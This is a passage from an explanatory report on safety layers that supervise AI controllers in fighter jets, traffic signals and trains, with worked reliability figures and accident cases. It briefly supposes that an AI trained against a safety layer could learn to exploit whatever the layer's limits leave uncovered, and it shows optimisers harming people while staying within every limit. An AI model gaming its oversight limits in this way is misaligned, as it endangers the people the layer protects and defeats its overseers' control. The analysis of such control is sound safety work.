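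Auto GCAS also stops intervening if a subsystem it relies on fails, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying, since the aircraft is then no less safe than one without the system. If an uncertified AI were flying, the same response would leave it unsupervised. A safety layer for an AI pilot would instead have to take control from the AI when it detects a fault in itself, which requires a fallback that works without the failed part.

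A January 2026 accident in Taiwan shows how hard that can be. An F-16V disappeared off the east coast at night after its pilot reported a mission computer fault. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the fault kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and the loss led to calls to install it sooner. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), pointed out that the system takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if the computer had failed. The same fault could therefore have disabled both the pilot's instruments and the safety layer, had it been installed.

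### The service record

The latest official count of aircraft saved dates from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. A company executive repeated those numbers as a minimum when she announced a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An undated page from the laboratory that helped develop the system, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Either the system has saved no more F-16s since 2022 or nobody has updated the figure.

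Each credited save involves some judgement about what would have happened without the system. After the Arizona incident, the instructor did not know whether the student had woken up and recovered the aircraft himself. The instructor and others worked it out later from a recording of the cockpit display.

Auto GCAS's reliability is less clear than its number of saves. Shapiro reports that the system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the end of development testing in 2010. If those tests resemble real emergencies, they support a failure rate below about one in 560, at 95% confidence. But the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal accidents in which an F-16 flies into the ground, which means it would fail to prevent one in 50. The two figures probably differ because real accidents include some in which the system does not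 activate or the pilot has turned it off.

Either failure rate is low enough for human pilots, who rarely need the collision-avoidance system. More than 600 F-16s carry it, and it made 12 saves between September 2014 and April 2022, or roughly one every eight months. If it failed in one emergency in 50, the fleet would lose an aircraft this way about once in 30 years. If an AI flew the same fleet and relied on the system once a month in each aircraft, there would be 7,200 emergencies a year. The fleet would then lose 144 aircraft a year at a failure rate of one in 50, or 13 at one in 560.

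### AI pilots in the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run the Air Combat Evolution programme since 2019. The programme put AI agents in control of the X-62A, an aircraft that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on a commercial aviation site, reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In September 2023, an agent fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 mph. In early 2026, an agent evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile, not a real one as the article's title suggests.

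The safety pilots aboard never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, according to MiGFlug. Sixty flights without a disengagement are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one disengagement in 20 flights. The switch may have gone unused because the AI flew safely throughout, or because automatic limits corrected it before the crew needed to act. Only the second explanation would be evidence for the separation argument, and telling the two apart would require a record of how often those limits intervened.

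If developers change an agent between flights, the 60 flights do not all test the same version. Together they could still test the safety layer, provided the layer stayed the same and had dangerous commands to correct. But the flights also tested the judgement of the trained pilots aboard. A safety pilot can notice hazards that nobody wrote into the envelope and take over before the aircraft reaches any limit. An aircraft flown by identical software without a crew would lack that protection.

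### Pushing against the limits

The X-62A has also been used to test the safety layer itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in September 2024 with a layer called Guardrails. It can supervise an AI, but on these flights it supervised a human pilot who had been told to try to break the limits. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It gives the fallback more weight as the safety margin shrinks, rather than switching to it abruptly.

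One limit restricted the force on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the force briefly exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g. The guardrails had capped the command correctly, but the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than modelled.

In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It did, but it bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit. A more forceful fallback would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. In a third test, the pilot flew at a virtual wall, and Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside it. The pilot then kept trying to roll into the wall for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft stayed parallel.

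Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The lead author is chief executive of 3Laws, which sells this kind of technology. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace, but the team also reports that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and its envelope did not cover this hazard. The team suggests adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow to prevent such losses of speed.

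A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, and in principle the guarantee doesn't depend on who gives the commands. But a pilot can try only a few combinations of commands in a handful of flights. An AI that trains for millions of simulated fights with the layer switched on could learn to exploit whatever the layer leaves uncovered, such as giving up speed for a tighter turn. Singletary and colleagues conclude that an add-on layer like theirs lets developers test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks". The flights support only the narrower claim that the layer held specified limits on this aircraft against bad commands, apart from the small overshoots.

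Cofer describes an experiment that comes closer to replacing the AI. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft on the ground was from the runway centreline, and the steering system used that estimate. The engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Monitors that used satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional image processing predicted when the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline and commanded it to slow down or stop.

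The monitors worked even with deliberately bad networks, as expected from the separation argument. But an aircraft that keeps stopping is of little use, and stopping on a runway carries its own risk. The designers therefore listed "minimize unnecessary stopping on runway" among the safety requirements. The slow command gave the network time to improve its estimate before a full stop became necessary. In this design, a worse network can still reduce safety by triggering the fallback more often on the runway.

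### Standards for bounding complex functions

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. They must explain any code the tests missed, since it might do something nobody asked for. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because nothing in the code can be traced to a requirement. Cofer proposes to meet the same goal at the level of the whole system, with an architecture that prevents any unintended behaviour in the network from affecting safety.

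The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use runtime assurance in aircraft. Its first edition, in 2017, covered the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft containing "complex functions", a term that includes learned components. Cofer says it was meant to persuade the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a monitor built to the standard is sufficient, so that manufacturers could change the complex function as they found new uses for a drone without having the vehicle certified again. The 2021 edition extended the scope to aircraft systems in general. Manufacturers can have this freedom only if the regulator accepts the standard as evidence, and the joint European and US process standard for learned components is still in development.

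Auto GCAS itself may have an easier path into civil aviation. A report on systems for small aircraft, held in the library of the FAA's technical centre, argues that the FAA should seriously consider Auto GCAS because it can turn an already catastrophic situation back into a normal one. This argument works for a layer that activates when a crash is otherwise almost certain, because such a layer does some good even if it fails half the time, as long as it causes no harm the rest of the time. A layer used to justify letting an uncertified AI fly has to meet a much higher standard, because the AI would not be flying without it.

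### NASA's machine-checked proof

NASA researchers have tried to support that higher standard with mathematics. Slagel and colleagues wrote the Simplex pattern into PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's check passes or the fallback could already take over successfully.
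2. If the AI takes control in a safe state and the monitor checks often enough, the system stays safe, and whenever the check fails, the fallback can still take over successfully.
3. From any state in which the fallback may take over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If an engineer proves these conditions for a particular aircraft, it follows from the rule that the combined system is safe. The engineer does not need to examine how the AI works internally.

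Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the framework to drones. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along a street between tall buildings. When they get too close, the fallback moves one of them sideways. The drones must stay a distance $D$ apart, either along the street or across it. The fallback has to start while the distance between them is still

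$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the top speed of each drone, $A$ is the sideways acceleration and $\tau$ is the longest time between two checks. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by $D$. For drones that fly at up to 20 m/s, accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and must stay 50 metres apart, the sideways move takes 5 seconds. With two checks a second, the fallback must start at 270 metres. With one check every two seconds, it must start at 330. The proof also requires $\tau$ to be shorter than the sideways move, here 5 seconds.

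In a related example, where one drone follows another, the researchers found a limit of this kind only when they tried to complete the proof. This is a practical benefit of formal methods, since a team relying on simulation might have picked a checking rate that happened to work in the cases it tried.

Like the side zones of the corridor rover, the formula relies on a speed limit for the AI, here $V_{\max}$. Developers can replace the AI freely only if the safety layer or the hardware enforces that limit. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. A mismatch between the model and the aircraft caused the Guardrails overshoot above 4 g.

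### How much assurance the AI still needs

Cofer raises the main objection from within the field, which is that engineers may not be able to build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the AI they supervise. A monitor that had to interpret camera images as well as the network does would need a network of its own, and would be no easier to verify. His taxiing example suggests a reply. The monitors there relied mainly on satellite positioning, with the other methods as backups, and only had to detect when the aircraft was about to stray too far, which is simpler than steering well. Auto GCAS also has a simpler task, because terrain doesn't move and a stored map is enough. The monitor's task is much harder in a dogfight, where the hazards include another aircraft whose pilot is trying to be unpredictable.

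Specialists also disagree about what still has to be shown for the AI. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers do not need to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, but warn that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in that controller. NASA's recommendations for civil aviation also include some assurance of the AI component.

Both statements can be right because how reliable the safety layer must be depends on how often the AI proposes a fatal manoeuvre. Commercial aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. If the AI proposes a fatal manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours, the layer may fail only once in a million emergencies to meet that threshold. Showing this by testing would take about three million recoveries without a failure, compared with the 1,670 in the Auto GCAS tests. If the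 AI proposes one only once in 100,000 hours, the layer may fail once in 10,000 emergencies, and 30,000 recoveries would be enough.

Evidence about the AI therefore reduces the proof required for the safety layer, but retraining can make that evidence out of date. Writing a maximum intervention rate into the approval could keep most of the freedom to update the AI. The operator would count interventions in service and ground any new version that exceeded the limit. This would work best for mild interventions that happen often enough for their rate to be measured. An event expected once in 100,000 flight hours would take ten years on average to occur in a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year.

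## Traffic signals: AI timing under a certified controller

A junction is easier to protect than an aircraft because its signals have only a few states, engineers can list the dangerous combinations in advance, and the lights can stop all traffic within seconds. The safety layer can therefore rule out conflicting greens almost completely, whatever program chooses the timings. It is harder to prevent the harm a timing program can do without breaking any of the layer's limits.

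### From the timing program to the lamps

At a US junction, a request for green passes through equipment in a roadside cabinet:

1. The optimiser, here an AI program, requests green for one or more streams of traffic.
2. The local controller converts the request into a permitted sequence of colours and times each step.
3. Load switches convert the controller's low-voltage signals into the 120 volts that power the lamps.
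4. A conflict monitor measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps. If it finds a dangerous combination, it switches the lamps from the controller to a separate flasher.

The optimiser is the only new part of the system. The U.S. Access Board's *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment* dates the first common US standard for the other parts to 1976. The controller and the conflict monitor form the safety layer, which can fall back on a backup timing program or flashing lights.

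Controllers work with signal groups, which are sets of signal heads that always show the same colour. Four settings make up most of the envelope:

- The minimum green is the shortest time a green must last once it has started.
- The amber is a fixed warning period between green and red.
- The clearance time is the shortest interval between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one. It includes the amber and usually a few seconds when both groups show red, so that people and vehicles can leave the junction.
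- The conflict matrix is the table of forbidden green pairs, with a clearance time for each pair.

The optimiser's place in the system varies. In the Netherlands it is a separate control application that sends requests to the controller over a network. CROW's *iVRI Interface TLC-FI, IDD TLC-FI* (2022), the national standard for this connection, lets one company's application run another company's controller. Flanders has adopted the same architecture, and Mobilidata's *iTLC Traffic signal optimization* makes the application responsible for the optimisation algorithm. The equipment maker SWARCO builds its learning program into the controller itself. Google's Green Light only makes suggestions, which city engineers use to adjust the timings themselves, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*

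### A request after three seconds

In this example, a main road meets a side road, and pedestrians cross the side road while the main road has green. The main road has a minimum green of 6 seconds, an amber of 3 seconds and a clearance time of 5 seconds before the side road may start. The pedestrian crossing has a minimum green of 5 seconds, followed by 4 seconds of flashing green. Its clearance time is 9 seconds, because the side road is 10 metres wide and a person walking at 1.2 m/s needs 8.3 seconds to cross it. These values are illustrative, since engineers set them separately for each junction.

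Three seconds after the main road turns green, the AI requests green for the side road and red for everyone else. Under the Dutch rules, the controller carries out the request like this:

| Time | Main road | Pedestrian crossing | Side road | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | green | green | red | The phase begins |
| 3 s | green | green | red | The AI requests the change, and the controller holds it |
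| 5 s | green | flashing green | red | The crossing's minimum green ends |
| 6 s | amber | flashing green | red | The main road's minimum green ends |
| 9 s | red | red | red | The amber and the flashing green end |
| 11 s | red | red | red | The main road's clearance time ends |
| 14 s | red | red | green | The crossing's clearance time ends |

The side road gets its green 11 seconds after the request because it has to wait for the longest clearance time among the groups that conflict with it, which here is the pedestrians'.

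The result is safe, but the premature request shortened the main road's green by 3 seconds. The main road could have stayed green until 9 seconds without delaying the side road. The controller publishes its clearance times to the application, and a well-designed optimiser uses them to plan. CROW also tells applications to produce correct sequences and timings without relying on the controller. That instruction adds nothing to the separation argument, but it keeps traffic moving and suggests that the standard was written to avoid depending on a single layer.

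### Requests the controller does not carry out

The Dutch controller delays a request that comes too early and ignores one for an impossible colour change. If an application leaves a signal on amber for too long, the controller turns it red.

The controller responds more severely if an application requests green for two conflicting groups in the same message. It treats the application as faulty and removes it from control. Another application or a local backup program takes over, or the junction goes to standby, usually with flashing amber lights. The removed application may not try to return until somebody has corrected the fault.

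The controller also takes over when the connection fails. The AI application and the controller exchange a regular signal to show that they are still working, and the session counts as lost if the signal stops for about five seconds. A poor connection could make control switch rapidly between the AI and the backup program, which is also a problem in Simplex designs. CROW warns that some roads might then get no green for a long time and that annoyed drivers might run the red light. Applications must therefore wait longer after each failed connection before trying again, and the controller keeps whichever program it has chosen in charge for at least three minutes.

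CROW also states that the controller does not check how long a signal stays red or green, a limit that matters a great deal for an optimiser.

### Checking the voltage at the lamps

A signal can show the wrong light even when the controller issues the right command, for instance because a load switch has stuck on. US cabinets therefore contain a malfunction management unit, the modern form of the conflict monitor, which measures what the lamps receive. The State of Connecticut requires the unit to trip when conflicting signals have been on together for 450 milliseconds, which hardly gives a waiting driver time to react, and not to trip for overlaps shorter than 200 milliseconds. The unit must also trip if a signal shows no light for a second. After either fault, it stays tripped until somebody resets it, even if the power fails in between.

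Engineers program the compatible pairs by soldering wires onto a card. Eberle Design's *MMU2-1600G series Malfunction Management Unit* (2020), a manufacturer's manual, describes a unit with 16 channels, which make 120 possible pairs. A wire marks a pair as compatible, and the unit treats every other pair as conflicting, so a forgotten wire causes needless flashing instead of a crash. Similarly, the unit has to keep the relay powered for the signals to work normally, so the lamps start to flash if the unit loses power.

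The manual's list of faults also includes an amber shorter than 2.7 seconds, but not a short green or a short walk signal. Even the amber check is only a floor. A driver at 80 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs an amber of

$$t = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v}{2a} = 1 + \frac{22.2}{2 \times 3} = 4.7 \text{ s}$$

to be able either to stop or to reach the line before red. A 3-second amber on that road would pass the check and still leave some drivers unable to do either.

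In Europe, CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), usually known as EN 12675, defines the controller as equipment that drives and monitors the signals. The standard lists four kinds of failure to consider: a missing red, a green shown to conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. The controller must check itself at power-up and continuously afterwards. After a major fault it goes into failure mode, in which the signals flash yellow or go dark.

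The demand rate is less of a problem here than for an aircraft because a monitor backs up the controller. Suppose that once in 100 years a controller develops a fault that would light conflicting greens, and that the monitor misses one such fault in 100. Conflicting greens would then reach the street once in 10,000 years at each junction, or once in ten years across a city with 1,000 junctions. An AI that requests hundreds of premature changes a day barely affects these figures, because they depend on how often the controller's timers break, and the timers run at every change of lights anyway.

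### What certification covers

EN 12675 applies to the controller, and CEN confirmed it as current in July 2024. National standards bodies choose which of its requirement classes apply in their country. A companion standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Road traffic signal systems*, covers development, testing, installation and maintenance. The US state of Connecticut accepts only monitors that its transport department has approved and that meet the national industry specification.

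Certifying the equipment does not verify that its settings are right for a particular junction. If an engineer leaves a pair of conflicting signal groups out of the matrix, a certified controller will allow both to go green. The soldered card in a US cabinet is a second, physically separate record of the same information, so a mistake has to appear in both records before it can cause a crash.

This matters for products that put the AI inside the controller. SWARCO's *AI-based Traffic Management* describes a system that needs no signal program. The user enters the conflict matrix, minimum greens, maximum waiting times and priorities through one interface. If the certified part of the controller keeps its own protected copy of the matrix, the single interface is only a convenience. If the optimiser and the safety checks read the same editable copy, one wrong entry makes both of them wrong.

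Separating the optimiser from the controller also does not remove the need to test them together. The Center for Transportation Studies' *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing* reports that University of Minnesota researchers developing a new timing algorithm first checked that it could operate safely with Hennepin County's controllers before modifying signals on the street. Whether the optimiser itself counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act is a separate legal question, and the EU uses traffic lights as one of its examples.

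### Results on real streets

Recent trials report 10% to 30% less delay. The trial closest to full AI control was in San Anselmo, California, where an AI program ran the signals at one busy junction in real time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30% and that the system cost the city 30 cents an hour, or about $2,600 for a year of continuous use. Because the trial covered only one junction, it couldn't measure how much of the delay moved to the next one.

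A larger trial in Oakland County, Michigan, has changed the timings at 13 signals. The University of Michigan's *Faster commutes in Oakland County* (2025) describes a system that recalculates the timings every few weeks, using location data from as few as 5% of vehicles. Delays fell by 30% and stops by 40% along four signals on 8 Mile Road, and the university reports a 20% improvement along nine signals on 12 Mile Road. The system does not control the lights live. Staff enter the new timings by hand at each junction, according to Michigan Public (2025), although the team expects to reprogram the signals remotely in future. Manual entry gives staff a chance to notice an odd plan before it runs, and remote updates would remove that chance unless the agency keeps a review step.

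Some of the Michigan gain probably comes from replacing old timing plans, so conventional retiming might have achieved part of it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) notes that agencies often reassess preset timings only every two to five years. The researchers also use the vehicle data to find the signals that would benefit most, so an average junction would probably gain less.

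The other field figures come from vendors. In spring 2026, Missouri City, Texas, evaluated an AI timing system on 16 signals along a state highway. NoTraffic's *Missouri City Cuts Corridor Delay as Traffic Surges 15%* reports that delay fell by 10.3%. City staff also timed their own drives along the route on paired Tuesdays, which makes this a better check than most vendor studies. In SWARCO's preliminary results from two Danish installations, waiting times fell by 5–10% or more. That gain is smaller than most of the others, but SWARCO compares its system with modern signals that already respond to traffic, so its results may be the best guide to what learning adds to a well-run junction.

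By contrast, ERTICO's *SWARCO Technology optimises traffic flow on intersections in Koge* reports SWARCO's figure of 47% less delay in the Danish town of Køge. The baseline was a fixed plan designed for routes that traffic was no longer taking.

Simulations give results in the same range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reduced delay by 11–31%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with optimised signals that respond to detectors. The gain shrank when traffic differed substantially from the training pattern. The simulated junction was isolated, and its sensors never failed.

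Less delay may also mean fewer dangerous situations, because a driver who arrives on green can't run a red light. NoTraffic reports 45% less red-light running in Missouri City. Crashes are too rare for such trials to measure. If 16 junctions have 20 injury crashes a year between them, a three-month trial would include five on average, and chance alone would often produce anything from two to eight.

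### What the limits leave open

In 2014, researchers gained access to live signal controllers in the United States. They could disrupt traffic, but the monitor still prevented conflicting greens. An intruder is a reasonable stand-in for the worst possible optimiser, so this supports the separation argument for the one hazard that the monitor covers. It also shows that a program can do a lot of harm without causing that hazard.

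**Long waits.** A program that plans one minute ahead and minimises total delay can keep a driver on a side road waiting for as long as the main road stays busy. Suppose letting one car out would delay 20 cars on the main road by 10 seconds each, a total of 200 vehicle-seconds. The program counts at most 60 seconds of benefit for the waiting driver, so it keeps postponing the side road's green light. The Dutch controller would allow this, and eventually the driver, or a pedestrian in the same position, will go through on red.

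A maximum waiting time would close this gap. SWARCO's program has one, but a limit that only the optimiser enforces is part of the performance layer. The controller could enforce a limit instead. A controller specification from RSMP Nordic includes a "dead lock" fault for a signal group that has requested green and stayed blocked for too long. The controller then goes into failure mode. Forcing the overdue green would be a better, less drastic response to a long wait.

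That would make monitoring harder, because the monitor would have to look ahead instead of checking a table. Suppose the limit is 120 seconds, every clearance time is 5 seconds and every minimum green is 6 seconds. If one road is close to its limit, the controller must end the current green by 115 seconds. If two conflicting roads will reach the limit together, it must end the current green by 104 seconds, because the second road has to wait for the first road's minimum green and another clearance time. A shield could calculate these deadlines in advance.

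**Short pedestrian times.** In the worked example, the crossing has a clearance time of 9 seconds, but somebody walking at 0.8 m/s needs 12.5 seconds to cross. Under an old plan with 20 seconds of steady green, side-road traffic starts at 29 seconds, so the slow walker can cross safely by stepping off within the first 16.5 seconds, as nearly everybody already waiting does. If an optimiser always cuts the green to its 5-second minimum, the traffic starts at 14 seconds, and the same person has to step off within 1.5 seconds to cross safely.

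Both plans respect every limit. Engineers chose the minimum as a lower limit that the old plan seldom came near, but an optimiser may run at that limit all day. An agency that connects an AI to an existing controller should therefore recheck the controller's minimum values, even though the certified equipment hasn't changed. Missouri City avoided the issue by leaving its pedestrian settings as they were.

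Sensors could also help by delaying the next green while someone is still on the crossing, as SWARCO suggests. If the sensor can only lengthen the clearance time, the crossing is no less safe than it was with fixed times, even when the sensor misses a pedestrian. This is no longer true if engineers shorten the fixed times because they trust the sensor.

**Delayed ambulances.** Many US controllers can interrupt the normal sequence to give an emergency vehicle green. Connecticut's specification requires the controller to be able to reach the ambulance's phase even under an active command to skip it, so an optimiser can't use such a command to block the ambulance. In the Dutch architecture, the controller is notified of an approaching emergency vehicle but responds together with the control application. Giving the controller its own emergency sequence would bring this hazard inside the envelope,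 but it would not help an ambulance stuck in a queue the optimiser had created two streets earlier.

**Queues that block the next junction.** A 100-metre road between two junctions holds about 14 queued cars per lane. If the signal at the far end is red and one car enters every two seconds, the road fills after 28 seconds of green, and the next few cars stop in the middle of the first junction. The conflict matrix doesn't cover this, but a controller with a detector at the exit could refuse green when the road is full. It would then have to treat a broken detector as a full road, which could leave the approach at red indefinitely.

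That rule can also clash with the maximum waiting time. When a driver has reached the waiting limit and the road ahead is full, no action satisfies both rules, so the designer has to rank them in advance. Blocking the junction is usually worse than a longer wait.

### The flashing fallback

Flashing signals are the last resort, but they are not a fully safe state. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires an amber before any green changes to red in a scheduled switch to flashing in California. But a conflict monitor may start the flashing at any moment, so a driver travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres from the line, can see a green turn into a flashing red too late to stop before it. This is still better than leaving two conflicting greens on, but it does not meet the requirement that the fallback be safe from every state in which it might start.

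Drivers also have to work out among themselves who has the right of way. California's guidance is to flash either yellow on the major road and red on the others, or red on every approach. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends red on all approaches after a malfunction and warns that mixed colours can go against what drivers expect. European controllers flash yellow or go dark, so drivers have to rely on signs and general priority rules.

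Most crash data on flashing signals comes from junctions that agencies deliberately set to flash at night. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, right-angle crashes fell at junctions where the city replaced night-time flashing with normal operation. Cities tend to make such changes where crashes have been frequent, so some of the fall may have happened anyway. However, a fault during rush hour would set the lights flashing in much heavier traffic.

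The effect on safety depends on how often the monitor trips and sets the lights flashing. Suppose crashes are three times as frequent while the lights flash, and a technician takes two hours to arrive and reset the monitor. One trip a year would raise the junction's expected crashes by about 0.05%, and one a week would raise them by 2.4%. An agency can keep the increase small by making a fixed timing plan the first fallback, so that even daily AI failures need not set the lights flashing. The Dutch controller can do this when it has a backup program ready.

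## Railways: automatic driving under train protection

On many railways, if a driver ignores a signal, equipment on the train applies the brakes before the train passes the furthest point it is allowed to reach. The equipment works the same way whether a person or software is driving, so railways can let software control the speed even if it has not been certified to the highest level. This division between driving and protection works less well for doors, fires and objects on the track, which the software must handle once there is no driver in the cab.

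### How a train gets permission to move

Three systems keep trains apart:

1. Train detection reports which sections of track are occupied.
2. The interlocking, a trackside safety system, grants a route only if the sections are empty, the points are locked in position and no other train has a conflicting route.
3. Train protection turns the route into a movement authority, which is permission to travel to a stated place, and brakes the train if it is about to go further or too fast.

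The interlocking does the same job as the conflict matrix at a road junction, and train protection adds the look-ahead. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train's movement authority runs to an End of Authority. *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019), from the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), defines this as the place where the train's target speed is zero. The on-board computer tracks the train's position and calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, much as in the earlier example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

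UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), written by the signalling industry, allows the on-board equipment one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and sets the same limit for the trackside equipment that a train meets on a typical journey. Both must be developed to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. For 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year, the on-board limit works out to about one dangerous failure in 200 years.

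This figure covers only failures in which the train exceeds the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". If train detection reports an occupied section as empty, ETCS can send a train into it and still meet its target. UNISIG states that safety depends crucially on information from outside ETCS, including the interlocking, train detection and data about the train itself. Some of the calculations also rely on assumptions about how often drivers make mistakes and how alert they are, which engineers have to recheck when software takes over the driving.

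### Who chooses the speed

Automatic train operation (ATO) is the performance layer. Railways grade automation from GoA1, where a person drives under train protection, to GoA4, where nobody on board can drive. At GoA2, software accelerates, brakes and stops the train, while a driver in the cab starts ATO, watches the track and takes over when something goes wrong. In its operational requirements, the EU's railway agency allows ATO to drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement (ERA, 2024).

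ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023), which covers GoA2, divides the driving into four tasks:

1. Calculate a speed profile that meets the timetable with as little energy as possible.
2. Calculate the highest speed that will not trigger an ETCS intervention.
3. Calculate how to stop accurately at the platform.
4. Command the motors and brakes to follow these three results.

The energy savings come from the first task. A train that cruises at 90 km/h instead of 100 takes 40 seconds longer over 10 kilometres, but needs 19% less energy to get up to speed. If the timetable has 40 seconds to spare, the train can save this energy and still arrive on time. ERA leaves the method to the supplier, so a learned optimiser could do the calculation.

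If the driving function commands too much speed, ETCS overrides it. When a human driver approaches a stop too fast, ETCS first gives warnings, then normally applies the service brake, and uses the emergency brake last. When ATO is driving, ETCS omits the warning sounds, and it also omits the service-brake intervention on the approach to a stop or a lower limit. ATO can therefore drive closer to the final limit, but if it exceeds that limit, the first intervention is an emergency stop. The train's builder must ensure that the safety system's brake commands take precedence and that ATO cannot apply power while the emergency brake is on. An optimiser that keeps exceeding the limit could not cause a collision by speeding, but the repeated hard braking could still injure standing passengers.

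Because ETCS supervises the speed, the driving function can have a much lower integrity level. Its designers aim for Basic Integrity, the railway grade below SIL 1. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) applies this grade to functions that are allowed to fail dangerously once every 100,000 hours or more often. That is at least 10,000 times the rate allowed for the ETCS equipment on the same train.

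### Automatic trains in service

Four trains on Hamburg's S21 line have carried passengers in this way since autumn 2022, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Automatic Train Operation*. A dispatching system described in PSI's *Dispatching system determines optimal driving profiles of the trains* combines the timetable with current conditions and sends each train an updated journey profile. This rescheduling can also be left to uncertified software, since a bad plan still has to pass through the interlocking and ETCS.

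Measured gains from lines in service are hard to find. IamExpat's *Deutsche Bahn unveils fully autonomous train in Hamburg* quotes a forecast by the chief executive of Siemens, which helped to develop the trains, of up to 30% more passengers and energy savings of more than 30%. The passenger figure could not be tested with only four automatic trains, because trains can run closer together only if most of those on the line are automatic.

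There are equally few well-documented cases of machine learning choosing the speed or schedule of passenger trains under ETCS. Conventional optimisation already handles both tasks well when the route, gradients and timetable are known in advance, so machine learning offers less benefit here than at a road junction. The main recent use of machine learning on trains is detecting obstacles on the track.

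### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The control system dated from the 1970s and used no AI, but it divided the work in the same way as ETCS and ATO. A protection subsystem sent each train a maximum speed, and a driving subsystem controlled the train within that limit. NTSB's official report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the collision to a failure in train detection.

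Washington's detection system used track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails of one section to a receiver. When a train enters, its wheels divert the signal, so the receiver loses it and the system marks the section as occupied. A broken cable or a failed transmitter has the same effect, so the common faults stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide.

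The Fort Totten fault added a false signal to the track circuit. An unwanted oscillation in the transmitter's electronics leaked through the equipment racks to the receiver, where it imitated the real signal. Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced a component of the circuit, and technicians had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. The new setting was within the design limits but strengthened the false signal. From then on, the circuit failed to detect almost every train and reported the section as empty.

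A train in the faulty section received no speed command, so it braked. Earlier trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, one driver was following another train at about 25 mph, where 45 was allowed, and the driver's train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The protection system had already stopped the next train behind it. After 39 seconds, the system raised that train's limit from zero to 55 mph, and the driving subsystem accelerated the train. That train's driver pressed the emergency brake once the stationary train came into view, but there was too little distance left to stop. The system was still sending the 55 mph command when the trains collided.

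The driving subsystem stayed within its limits throughout. A better one would have helped only if it had its own way of detecting the train ahead. The NTSB also found that the circuit would have missed the stationary train whether a person or the computer was driving that train. The drawback of the separation argument is that an error in the safety layer's information goes uncorrected.

A different monitor could have prevented the collision with the same sensors. The protection subsystem used only the current reading of each circuit, which was the same for an empty section as for one with an undetected train. The earlier readings differed, because they showed a train entering the section and never appearing in the next one. A rule that kept a section marked as occupied until the train was detected further along would have held the following train, but it would also have caused more delays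 whenever a circuit failed.

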